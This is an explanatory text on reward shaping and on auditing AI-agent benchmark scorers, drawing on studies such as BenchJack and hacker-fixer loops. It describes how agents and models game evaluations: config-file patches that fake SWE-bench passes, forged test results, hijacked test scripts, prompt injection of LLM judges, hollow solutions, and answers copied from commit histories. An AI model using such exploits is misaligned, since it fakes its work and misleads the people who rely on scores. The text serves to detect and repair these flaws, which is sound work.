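Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they explain that their first reward function gave the agent a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

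The lap game can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer removes the ring and instead pays 3 points for every move forward along the track, with no charge for moving back. Finishing is now worth about 139 points, including the hints. A car that shuttles forward and back forever earns 3 points every second step, which is worth about 151 points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

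γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs at least as much. Written out over a whole trajectory of T steps, with the discounting, the bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term in the middle. Only the ends remain:

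γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the game ends, or if the game goes on forever with bounded potentials and γ below 1, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total bonus from a given start, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best.

In the lap game, let the potential be 3 points for each position the car has advanced. Moving from position 5 to position 6 earns 0.99 × 18 − 15 = 2.82 points, and moving back loses 18 − 0.99 × 15 = 3.15. A car that moves forward and then back loses 0.30 points in total, after the second step is discounted. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop can still carry a positive bonus, and that the guarantee applies to the total. A car that drives straight to the finish collects bonuses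 on the way and loses them all on the last step, when the potential drops from 60 to zero. Its return is 81.8, the same as without the bonuses, while a car that moves back and forth forever gets nothing overall.

The potential has to be zero at every ending, including the time limit. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 6 points per position and to zero at the finish, but doesn't set it to zero when time runs out after 25 steps. A car that parks just before the line then keeps a bonus of 0.99²⁵ × 120 = 93.3 points, which is more than it would get for finishing.

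Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from rescaling the whole reward. Other added rewards may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that they are.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that an inaccurate potential still leaves the order of the policies the same. It can slow learning, though, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed depends on how the designer defines the potential. Because the guarantee covers only the order of the policies, a training run that stops early may still end with a poor policy.

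Designers can also change the potential during training, provided that each bonus uses the first state's potential as it was when the agent left and the second state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns about systems that store and replay old steps. If the program updates the second state's potential in a stored bonus but not the first's, the terms no longer cancel.

Potential-based shaping does not correct a wrong base reward. If the ring of markers is part of the game's own scoring, as the targets were in the boat race, adding a potential leaves finishing at 81.8 and circling at 300, because the method preserves the order of the policies even when that order is wrong. Designers therefore need to separate the reward for outcomes from the hints before using the method. Knox and colleagues studied in detail eight papers with clear shaping, and none described this separation.

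### Short training runs as a probe

Comparing trajectories finds only the flaws that somebody thought to write down. A short training run can find others, because the algorithm will move towards whatever behaviour the function rewards. The developer needs a separate measure of the goal to recognise these flaws.

The run should log:

- the average return, with each part of the reward shown separately;
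- the separate measure, on a random sample of episodes at every checkpoint;
- the length of episodes or outputs, and how episodes end;
- the full record of the highest-scoring episodes, for someone to read.

Here is an invented run of the original lap game with a 200-step limit. The separate measure is the share of races the car finishes. Cars that neither finish nor circle earn nothing.

| Checkpoint | Races finished (%) | Races spent circling (%) | Average return |
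|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 45.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 88.1 |
| 4 | 30 | 65 | 193.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 97 | 253.6 |

Judged by the return alone, this run looks successful. The share of finished races first shows a problem at checkpoint 4, but the hand calculation shows one earlier. A car that drives straight to the finish can earn at most 81.8 points, and the average return is already 88.1 at checkpoint 3. An average above that maximum means that some episodes are earning points in another way, even while the share of finished races is still improving.

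The developer should decide in advance when to stop. Reasonable rules are to stop when the average return passes the honest maximum, when the separate measure falls at two checkpoints in a row while the return rises, or when the budget runs out. Each checkpoint needs enough episodes to distinguish a real fall from chance. With a success rate near 50 percent, a difference between two checkpoints of up to about 14 percentage points could be chance at 100 episodes per checkpoint, compared with about 4 points at 1,000 episodes.

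*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, with a program or a small language model checking the answers. At each checkpoint, it sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark the responses as a separate measure. One of the small checking models had done well on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards moved well away from GPT-4o's marks. Those marks later fell steeply, and training collapsed. A 200-iteration trial would have found nothing wrong, so a short run without problems is evidence only that runs of similar length are safe.

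The separate measure must not share the reward's flaws. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained language models that operate a computer by typing commands. In an early experiment, the reward was half the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 for passing all of them. An agent that passed eight of ten tests and then stopped earned 0.4, and continuing was worth the effort only if it had a fair chance of passing the rest. During training, the reward rose and so did scores on held-out tasks of the same kind, but scores on outside benchmarks fell and the outputs became shorter. Yao and colleagues concluded that the agent had mainly learned to declare the task complete too early, which the held-out tasks could not reveal because they used the same kind of scorer.

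When Yao and colleagues started with a model that had seen a wider range of examples, the same partial reward improved the outside scores. They suggest that an agent that can solve the tasks has less need for shortcuts. A probe with a weaker model may therefore find exploits that the final model would not use, and it may also miss exploits that only a stronger model can find. For both reasons, the probe should start from the model that the developer plans to train.

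Rewards that give partial credit need particularly careful logging. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which software can prove that a program meets its specification. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But programs that built without passing verification also earned reward, so the average alone could not show how many programs were correct. The paper then inspected individual attempts for degenerate strategies. Logging fully verified programs separately would immediately show part of the gap between reward and correctness.

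Trial runs have led developers to fix their reward functions. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in changing environments, used its scorer as a reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which caused the LLM judge to pass them wrongly. *Gaia2* added a check on the style of the answers, and the agent no longer exploited the judge in later experiments. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to change a reward because it measured the outcome wrongly, as happened here, but not merely to make the agent learn faster.

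### When the reference program is wrong

Some reward functions compare the agent's work with a reference program that is supposed to be correct. In one training task that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent was given an old program that decides whether a software version meets a requirement, such as "1.0.0 or later", and had to work out its rules and write a replacement. The scorer ran both programs on test inputs and gave full reward if their outputs matched.

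The old program was broken and reported success on every simple case the agent tried, even when asked whether version 0.9.0 was 1.0.0 or later. The agent noted that the program seemed to have a bug. It then wrote a replacement that ignores its input and always reports success, and earned full reward.

The comparison worked as its designers intended, so reading the scorer would not have revealed the fault, but two of the quick tests would have. In the first, a trivial agent submits a script that always returns success and gets a perfect score. In the second, a variant of the trajectory test, a replacement that compares versions correctly scores lower than the empty replacement because it disagrees with the reference program. A reference program needs its own short list of test inputs with known answers, including some that it must reject.

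The task came from TMax, a public collection of about 14,400 synthetic training environments. One faulty task among thousands may have little effect on a model. But an agent trained on many of them regularly practises looking for weak points in the reward instead of solving the problem.

### Automated review

Comparing trajectories by hand is impractical for 14,400 environments, so Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each environment's instructions, scorer and set-up and decide whether a competent agent that followed the instructions would pass. The model chose from eight verdicts, including "clean", a scorer that accepts unsolved tasks, a scorer that contradicts the instructions, and an answer left where the agent can read it. It judged only 35.8 percent of the environments clean. The most common fault, at 40.4 percent, was a scorer too weak to tell whether the agent had done the task. Two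 other collections had even fewer clean environments, at 10.1 and 3.3 percent.

To test the verdicts, Yao and colleagues gave 120 of the environments to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, without showing it the first model's labels. The two chose the same verdict in only 22.5 percent of cases, partly because one environment can have several faults. They agreed much more often on whether there was any fault:

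| GPT-5.4's verdict | Claude also found it clean | Claude found a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (15) | 6 | 9 |
| Faulty (105) | 11 | 94 |

Judging by agreement between two models, a "faulty" verdict is therefore fairly dependable, but a "clean" verdict is not. With only 15 clean cases, the true rate of agreement on them could be anywhere from about one in six to two in three.

Filtering still seems to help. Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 environments that had passed the review and that GPT-5.4 could solve. It averaged 19.4 percent on four outside benchmarks, compared with 17.7 percent for a model trained on 3,500 environments picked at random. Their recipe also included a penalty for repeating commands, so the review may not account for the whole difference.

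*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested which scorer faults matter most, using rules that allow or block an agent's actions, where the correct answer is always computable. The experiment measured each flawed scorer's error before training, then how much true reward was lost by training on it. For the same amount of error, scorers that were too lenient did 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict, so an auditor with limited time should look first for cases the scorer wrongly accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for these cases automatically before training, by running a lenient and a strict version of the scorer on many generated answers and inspecting those where they differ.

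Language models now write reward functions too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2024 system in which GPT-4 proposes reward code and an evolutionary search tries hundreds of versions in simulation. This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warned about. The search will keep a flawed reward if the measure used to select the best version has the same flaw. A later system, CARD, also evaluates the code by which trajectories it scores higher, which is close to the hand test for the lap game. *LocusRL* (2026) mentions a different approach, the Alignment Auditor, which infers the objective a model has learned and uses the uncertainty in that estimate to guide changes to the reward.

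The reviewing model in Yao and colleagues' filter reads the environments without running them, so it can miss a fault that appears only when a program runs, like the one in the version checker. Running an empty answer and a constant answer in every environment would catch some of these faults with little effort. People's time is best spent on the environments that pass both tests, since those will train the model.

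## Auditing the program that computes the score

Most agent benchmarks use an ordinary program to compute the score. An auditor can read the program line by line, but the score also depends on the machine it runs on, the files it opens and the other programs it calls. The agent may be able to change any of these.

### From task to score

A coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified produces a score in five steps:

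1. *Task.* The benchmark gives the agent a description of a bug in a real project.
2. *Environment.* The agent works on a copy of the project, with tools for reading and editing files.
3. *Submission.* The agent hands in a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. *Tests.* The benchmark applies the patch inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and runs the project's tests there.
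5. *Result.* A program reads what the tests printed and records a pass if the required tests succeeded.

A scorer has to read something the agent produced, but it can be exploited if it also relies on evidence about the submission that the agent could alter. Security engineers call the line between what an outsider can change and what a program relies on a *trust boundary*. On SWE-bench Verified, this boundary should separate the patch, which the agent writes, from the test results used to score it.

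*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a patch can change the test results that a benchmark uses for scoring. The benchmark restores its known test files before running the tests, so an agent gains nothing by editing them, but it leaves any other files that the patch adds. The test framework automatically loads one kind of configuration file, which can change the outcome each test reports. A patch that adds nine lines of configuration and fixes nothing passes all 500 tasks.

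The refund benchmark needs to limit which parts of its database the agent can change. The agent has to write to the list of refunds, because that is its job, and the scorer has to read that list. The agent should be able to read the data it needs, but not change the stored answers or the order records.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed published cases of reward hacking on benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes.

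| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | On SWE-bench Verified, a file from the agent's patch loads into the process that runs the tests |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | NetArena, which tests network management, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository |
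| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs the agent's text as a program | AgentBench's database tasks can treat the agent's final answer as Python code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can act as instructions to an LLM judge | WebArena, which tests web browsing, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any text that contains the right characters | One reply listing the numbers from 0 to 999 passes many WebArena tasks |
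| Logic gap | Some path through the scoring code skips the check | MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work, does not count a submission as a failure if it makes the grader crash |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a set of long coding projects, reads the reward from a file in a folder that the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | AgentBench runs its database tasks with administrator rights and access to the host machine's container controls |

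The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list the flaw in SWE-bench Verified as an isolation failure in one place and as trusting untrusted output in another, so an auditor doesn't need to spend long choosing a label.

Flaws that are harmless separately can also be exploitable together. MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and keeps the test answers in a folder that the agent cannot read. But it creates those answers by splitting Kaggle's public data with a fixed, public random seed. An agent with internet access can download the data, repeat the split and submit the correct answers. Either blocking internet access or keeping the seed secret would prevent this.

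### Thirty questions

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, the handling of the agent's output, LLM judges, string matching, scoring logic and permissions. These are some of the things they ask a designer to confirm:

- The scoring code runs outside the agent's container.
- The scorer never runs the agent's text as code.
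- Crashed tasks stay in the denominator.
- The scoring code calls the checking functions that it imports.
- An empty response scores zero on every task.
- The agent can reach only the internet hosts that its task needs.

The seventh group covers an attack on the whole pipeline and a review of the scoring code. For each input the scorer reads, the reviewer asks what would happen if the agent controlled it. On the refund benchmark, the agent controls the refund entries by design. If the shop added a check on refund amounts, an agent that also controlled the recorded prices could make an inflated refund look correct. An agent that controlled the list of requests to score could delete the hard ones.

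A checklist can still miss a serious flaw. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed SWE-bench Verified with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, recorded no vulnerabilities and called the evaluation process secure. They had checked whether the agent could access the correct answers and found that it could not. Their questions about unit tests covered the quality of the tests, but not whether a patch could change the test results.

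### Mapping, scanning and building a demonstration

Answering 30 questions by hand for every new version of a benchmark takes a lot of work, so Wang and colleagues automated the audit. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. (The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code.)

1. *Mapping.* The coding agent finds the official command that runs the benchmark, the scoring code, the environment the evaluated agent works in, and every point where that agent's data reaches the scorer. It also lists all the tasks.
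2. *Scanning.* It checks for each of the eight classes and cites the file and line where it finds a flaw. It then records how severe each flaw is and which tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help with recognisable patterns, such as running text as code, but they miss most errors of logic.
3. *Building a demonstration.* It writes a script that runs the benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything. It then revises the script to cover more tasks, and checks that the script obeys the rules.

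The third stage exists because a list of suspected flaws is hard to verify, but anyone can check a score by running the script.

The demonstration script may use only what an agent under evaluation could see and do. It has to start the benchmark with the official command and use the benchmark's normal agent scaffold, if there is one that works. A stand-in replaces the language model and returns replies prepared in advance. The script may not edit the benchmark beforehand, give the agent extra tools or depend on a mistake by the person running the test.

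Without this rule, every benchmark would fail the audit, because anyone who runs a scorer can edit it to print 100. If a demonstration succeeds while obeying the rule, some sequence of model replies would have earned the same score in a normal run. But the rule does not limit what knowledge can be used to write those replies. BenchJack reads all the scoring code first, which an agent under evaluation often cannot do. Wang and colleagues call its method "clairvoyant".

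Two of the ten demonstrations do not strictly follow the rule. BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat, yet the MLE-bench demonstration downloads Kaggle's data. In the WebArena demonstration, the stand-in for the agent's model also replaces the LLM judge and approves its own answers. A substitute website supplies the page content that some tasks check for. An agent under evaluation could not replace the judge or the website, so the WebArena result probably overstates what it could achieve.

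### What the audits found

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. The table shows how many tasks each demonstration passed without solving them. The last column comes from a second audit, after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | First audit | Second audit, after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 (15%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
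| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |

In the first audit, nine of the ten demonstrations scored about 90 percent or more. AgentBench was the exception because it combines five kinds of task, and the exploit worked only on the database tasks. (The paper gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks in its list of benchmarks, but 241 in its detailed results.)

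A lower exploit score may only mean that the attacker has not yet found every flaw. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) covers an earlier audit by the same team, in which the exploit scored 73 percent on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. The later BenchJack demonstration passed every OSWorld task. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, so these results do not measure how common such flaws are across all benchmarks.

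### Count the tasks, not the flaws

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Code execution and logic gaps were among the most common classes, but exploiting them often took separate work for each task. Isolation failures were rarer and tended to affect every task. The main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks was isolation failure, trusting untrusted output, or both.

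Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 41 flaws. One flaw lets an agent fake every task, and each of the other 40 lets it fake a single, different task. If the designers fix only the 40, an agent can still fake every task, whereas fixing only the one reduces the share it can fake from 100 to 8 percent. Counting the flaws fixed would make the first repair look forty times as useful as the second.

A benchmark-wide flaw is also easier for a model to learn than task-specific flaws, because training rewards the same trick on every task. The model would have to discover each task-specific flaw separately.

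In OSWorld, the check for one task takes text from the agent's machine and runs it as code on the grading machine. That code could change the scores of all the remaining tasks. An auditor should therefore record how many scores a flaw could change, even if only one task triggers it.

### Repairs that stopped only the first exploit

For the repair study, Wang and colleagues gave a second coding agent each demonstration and the list of flaws, and had it patch the benchmark. They tested the patches by rerunning the old exploit and then having BenchJack audit the patched benchmark from the beginning.

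Almost all the old exploits stopped working after the repairs. But in the new audits, the number of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena. On FrontierSWE, MLE-bench and SkillsBench, the new exploits passed as many tasks as the old ones had. Rerunning the old exploit is therefore very weak evidence that a repair works.

Many of the failed repairs added checks inside an environment that the agent still controlled. On SkillsBench, a clean-up step deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used larger files. On Terminal-Bench, the patched scorer put a secret code around the test output to show that it was genuine. But the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so the scorer put the correct code around forged results.

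Moving the scorer away from the agent worked better. The repair to SWE-Bench Pro made the scorer's working files read-only, saved the output separately, cut off the network and interpreted the test logs outside the container. The new exploit passed 23 percent of tasks on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80 percent on the repaired SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, it passed 171 of the 266 tasks in Python projects and none of the 465 in other languages.

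Wang and colleagues concluded that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the grader reads came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. But isolation cannot protect an answer that is already public. The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, and the second audit used a new random split each time. However, the test files kept Kaggle's original row numbers, so an agent could look up the answers in the public data.

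Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where repairs had worked well. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each, and none on OSWorld or WebArena. Claude Code was both the attacker and the repairer in these rounds, so a different attacker might still find an exploit.

Some of the patches also made tasks impossible. One OSWorld patch gives zero on any task where the scorer takes the expected answer from the agent's machine. This stops agents from faking these tasks, but it also stops honest agents from passing them. On MLE-bench, a submission now has to beat the gold-medal threshold, not just equal it. In one contest the threshold is a perfect score, so nobody can win gold.

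### Weak tests also reward honest mistakes

Some flaws raise a score only if an agent attacks the scorer. Zhu and colleagues found one in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing or overwriting the files. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100 percent without solving any task.

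A weak test can accept honest mistakes, which raises the score of a system that never tries to cheat. In KernelBench, models write kernels, programs that run on graphics chips. The scorer compared each kernel with a reference program on random inputs. The numbers in those inputs varied, but their shape and memory layout did not, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published kernels and estimated that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

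Adding more random inputs doesn't help if they are all of the wrong kind. For example, ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A program that always returns zero would pass a test of ReLU on a million negative inputs.

On WebArena, Zhu and colleagues found that the scorer ignored irrelevant text around a correct answer, and that the LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". They estimated that these faults overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. This overstatement is similar in size to the effect of BenchJack's second WebArena exploit, which passed 6 percent of the tasks by relying only on weak string matching.

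CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether an agent can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent sends a database a command to pause only if a condition is true, then uses the response time to tell whether it is. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database log, but a command can appear there without running. Correcting this check reduced the overestimate of agents' success rate by about 33 percentage points.

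Another CVE-Bench attack requires the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this test so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. They found that the agents could contact the server themselves, because both were on the same network. Blocking that route lowered the success rate by 10 points.

Small faults in the tests matter most when people use a benchmark to rank systems. Zhu and colleagues cite a study which found that incorrect patches could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, enough to make 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

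A scorer may also depend on something that neither the agent nor the benchmark controls. Part of OSWorld uses live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when those sites changed. One agent's score on that part was 28 percentage points too low as a result.

### Existence, discovery and cheating

Wang and colleagues accept that an exploitable benchmark has not necessarily been exploited. They did not show that leading models use these exploits in normal evaluations, and they say that models might find some of them hard to construct. A designer who argues that repairing the scorer achieves little, because a dishonest developer can cheat on any benchmark, is treating three different situations as one.

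| Situation | Evidence for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit exists | A demonstration that uses only what an agent could see and do | Repairing the scorer |
| A model finds and uses it | The logs of the evaluation | Repairing the scorer and reading the logs of passed tasks |
| The developer cheats | A much lower score when someone else runs the system on new tasks | Independent testing |

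Reward hacking comes from the model's own behaviour during an unmodified run, whereas a developer cheats by arranging the score, for instance by storing the answers in the scaffold or editing the results. BenchJack's instructions make the same distinction by forbidding demonstrations that exploit the scaffold. If a model learns an exploit during training without anyone intending it, using that exploit is still reward hacking.

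Models find exploits by themselves. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old evaluation logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The share of attempts that succeeded by cheating ranged from 0.1 to 4.8 percent depending on the kind of cheating, and these figures are lower bounds. The highest rate came from an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Several models found the same loopholes.

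On SWE-bench Verified, models also tried to edit the tests, but this failed because the benchmark restores them before grading. OpenAI's o3 tried to make the tests load a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, but CAISI says this never worked. These attempts targeted the same part of the scorer as the BenchJack exploit, so models may try something close to that exploit. BenchJack also shows that a commercial coding agent can find such flaws when it is given the scoring code and told to look for them. An agent that has internet access during its evaluation could read the code of any public benchmark.

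Undetected exploits can change a published result considerably. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' commit histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61 percent, although it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. A developer who did not read the logs could publish such a score in good faith. A repaired environment would have prevented the copying.

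An audit shows whether a benchmark can be exploited, while a log review shows how often a system exploited it. Suppose a system passes 70 percent of its tasks and the benchmark has an exploit that works on all of them. Based on the audit alone, the honest pass rate could be anything from 0 to 70 percent. If a log review finds that the system used the exploit on 5 percent of all tasks, and the review missed nothing, the honest rate is between 65 and 70 percent. The audit makes the review easier because the reviewer knows which files and commands to look for.

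Most people who rely on a score are exposed to honest developers' mistakes as well as to falsified results. Repairing the scorer reduces the risk from mistakes, but it will not stop a developer who is willing to falsify results. A developer who plans to train a model on the benchmark has a stronger reason to repair it, and should assume the model will find any exploit BenchJack can find.

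## Repairing a metric without rejecting honest work

Some repairs to BenchJack's ten benchmarks stopped only the exploit that prompted them, and others made tasks impossible for honest agents. Anyone who repairs a metric therefore needs to measure two rates before and after the change. The *attack success rate* is how often deliberate attempts to score without doing the task succeed. The *benign pass rate* is how often the scorer accepts honest attempts. The repair should leave the benign pass rate unchanged, usually below 100 percent because honest agents also make mistakes. The attack success rate means little by itself, because a scorer that rejects everything has a rate of zero.

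### Four kinds of repair

The table lists four kinds of repair, with the best first. The examples come from the refund benchmark.

| Repair | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the opportunity | Keep the stored answers where the agent cannot write | Set-up work, and the scorer may miss honest output saved in an unexpected place |
| Observe more | Read the reply, the amount and the entries for other orders | Longer runs, and new checks may demand things that nobody asked for |
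| Change the scoring rule | Score the 60 valid requests and the 40 invalid ones separately | New scores are not comparable with old ones |
| Penalise a named exploit | Give no point for a refund of zero | An agent can enter a refund of one cent instead |

Removing the opportunity comes first because it also blocks exploits that nobody has found. If the agent cannot write to the stored answers, it doesn't matter how many ways of editing them exist. But isolating the scorer does nothing about a worthless submission that passes weak tests, and these are very common. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 successful exploits by three leading models on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In 428 of them, the agent replaced or altered programs on the machine, which an isolated scorer should mostly prevent. In 2,243, or 62 percent, the agent submitted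 a solution with no real logic in it, and the tests accepted it. (One exploit can belong to several categories.)

When a solution passes without doing any of the task, the test needs a better way to observe what the solution does. In one task, an agent had to write a script that judges the health of disks from diagnostic data. The test files had names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent wrote a script that read the names and ignored the data. Renaming the files would expose this. In another task, the agent had to repair a program that copies disk images. Its replacement program gave the original file a second name instead of copying it, so the test compared the file with itself and found no difference. Changing the supposed copy and checking that the original stays the same would expose the missing copy.

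Extra tests take time to run. *VeriScale* expanded the test suites of a code-generation benchmark more than 83-fold, and the scores of eight models dropped sharply. A smaller version, 14 times the original size, exposed the same weaknesses in a fraction of the time. Tests can also become too strict, as some did on SWE-bench Verified.

Changing the scoring rule is the right repair when the scorer has enough information but rewards the wrong thing. Length control for LLM judges and potential-based shaping are examples. A new rule creates new incentives, so the auditor has to rerun the trivial agents.

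Penalising a specific exploit is quick, and it helps when agents already use the exploit and a better repair will take weeks. But it leaves every other exploit open. For example, one task asks the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed it in three separate ways: by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, and by replacing the program that reports the screen sizes with one that prints the expected answer.

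### The hacker–fixer loop

Repairing exploits one at a time by hand is slow, and the next exploit often appears only after the first repair. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both the search for exploits and their repair. They first told three leading models to pass tasks from five command-line benchmarks without solving them. The models could not read the scoring code, but they found exploits for 323 of 1,968 tasks (16 percent). An LLM judge separated exploits from honest solutions, and a manual check of the first 49 tasks with an exploit found no mistakes by the judge.

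The loop uses three language-model agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver.

1. *Precheck.* The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the task is left out.
2. *Attack.* The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets three tries, and can read summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
3. *Patch.* The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the scorer or the environment to block it. It can also decide that the hacker solved the task honestly, in which case it changes nothing.
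4. *Validation.* The solver tries the task once with the patch in place. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.
5. *Repeat.* The next attack targets the patched version, for up to ten rounds.

The hacker can read the scorer's source code in all but the last rounds, although the patched benchmark is meant for agents that cannot. Seeing the code makes up for the limits of the hacker's ability. On KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs, the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. One hacker noticed from the code that it could raise this ratio by slowing down the reference, and earned a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code used this exploit twice, while no attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code.

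Fixers can also add general patches to a common store, and fixers on other tasks merge them into their own scorers. All the KernelBench tasks use the same scoring program, so a patch for one task usually works for the others. The final scorer for the first KernelBench task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the patched scorers against stronger models. For the tests with documented exploits, they described a known exploit to the attacker and asked the attacker to carry it out.

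| Test | Attacker | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, documented exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 0 |
| KernelBench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 0 |
| KernelBench, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench, documented exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 39 |
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 17 |

The KernelBench figures are for one task, which represents the others because all the tasks use the same scorer. The Terminal-Bench figures cover 77 tasks, each with its own tests, so a patch for one task is less likely to help another.

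The documented Terminal-Bench exploits were also harder to block. All eight hijack programs or files that the agent and the scorer share. The most successful one leaves a background process running that replaces the test script when the script appears. It worked in 87.3 percent of attempts before the patches and 72.9 percent afterwards. Patches inside a container that the agent controls had also failed on BenchJack's benchmarks.

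A repair can make a metric easier to attack. In one variant of the experiment, where the hacker could not read the scoring code but the fixers still shared patches, the success rate of documented exploits on Terminal-Bench rose from 42.9 to 50.7 percent. These figures exclude solutions that an LLM judge classified as honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added new scripts for attackers to hijack, and that the hacker never tried the kind of exploit in the documented list.

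### Patches that reject honest solutions

The zeros for KernelBench come from a corrected version of the patched scorer. The version the loop produced had a benign pass rate of 0 percent after rounds 5, 8 and 13, compared with 98 percent for the original scorer.

To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference solution, which doesn't use PyTorch's standard method for loading custom graphics code. The task instructions show that method as the normal way to answer, but the fixers blocked it along with the exploits. Because the reference solution still passed, the validation step didn't detect the error.

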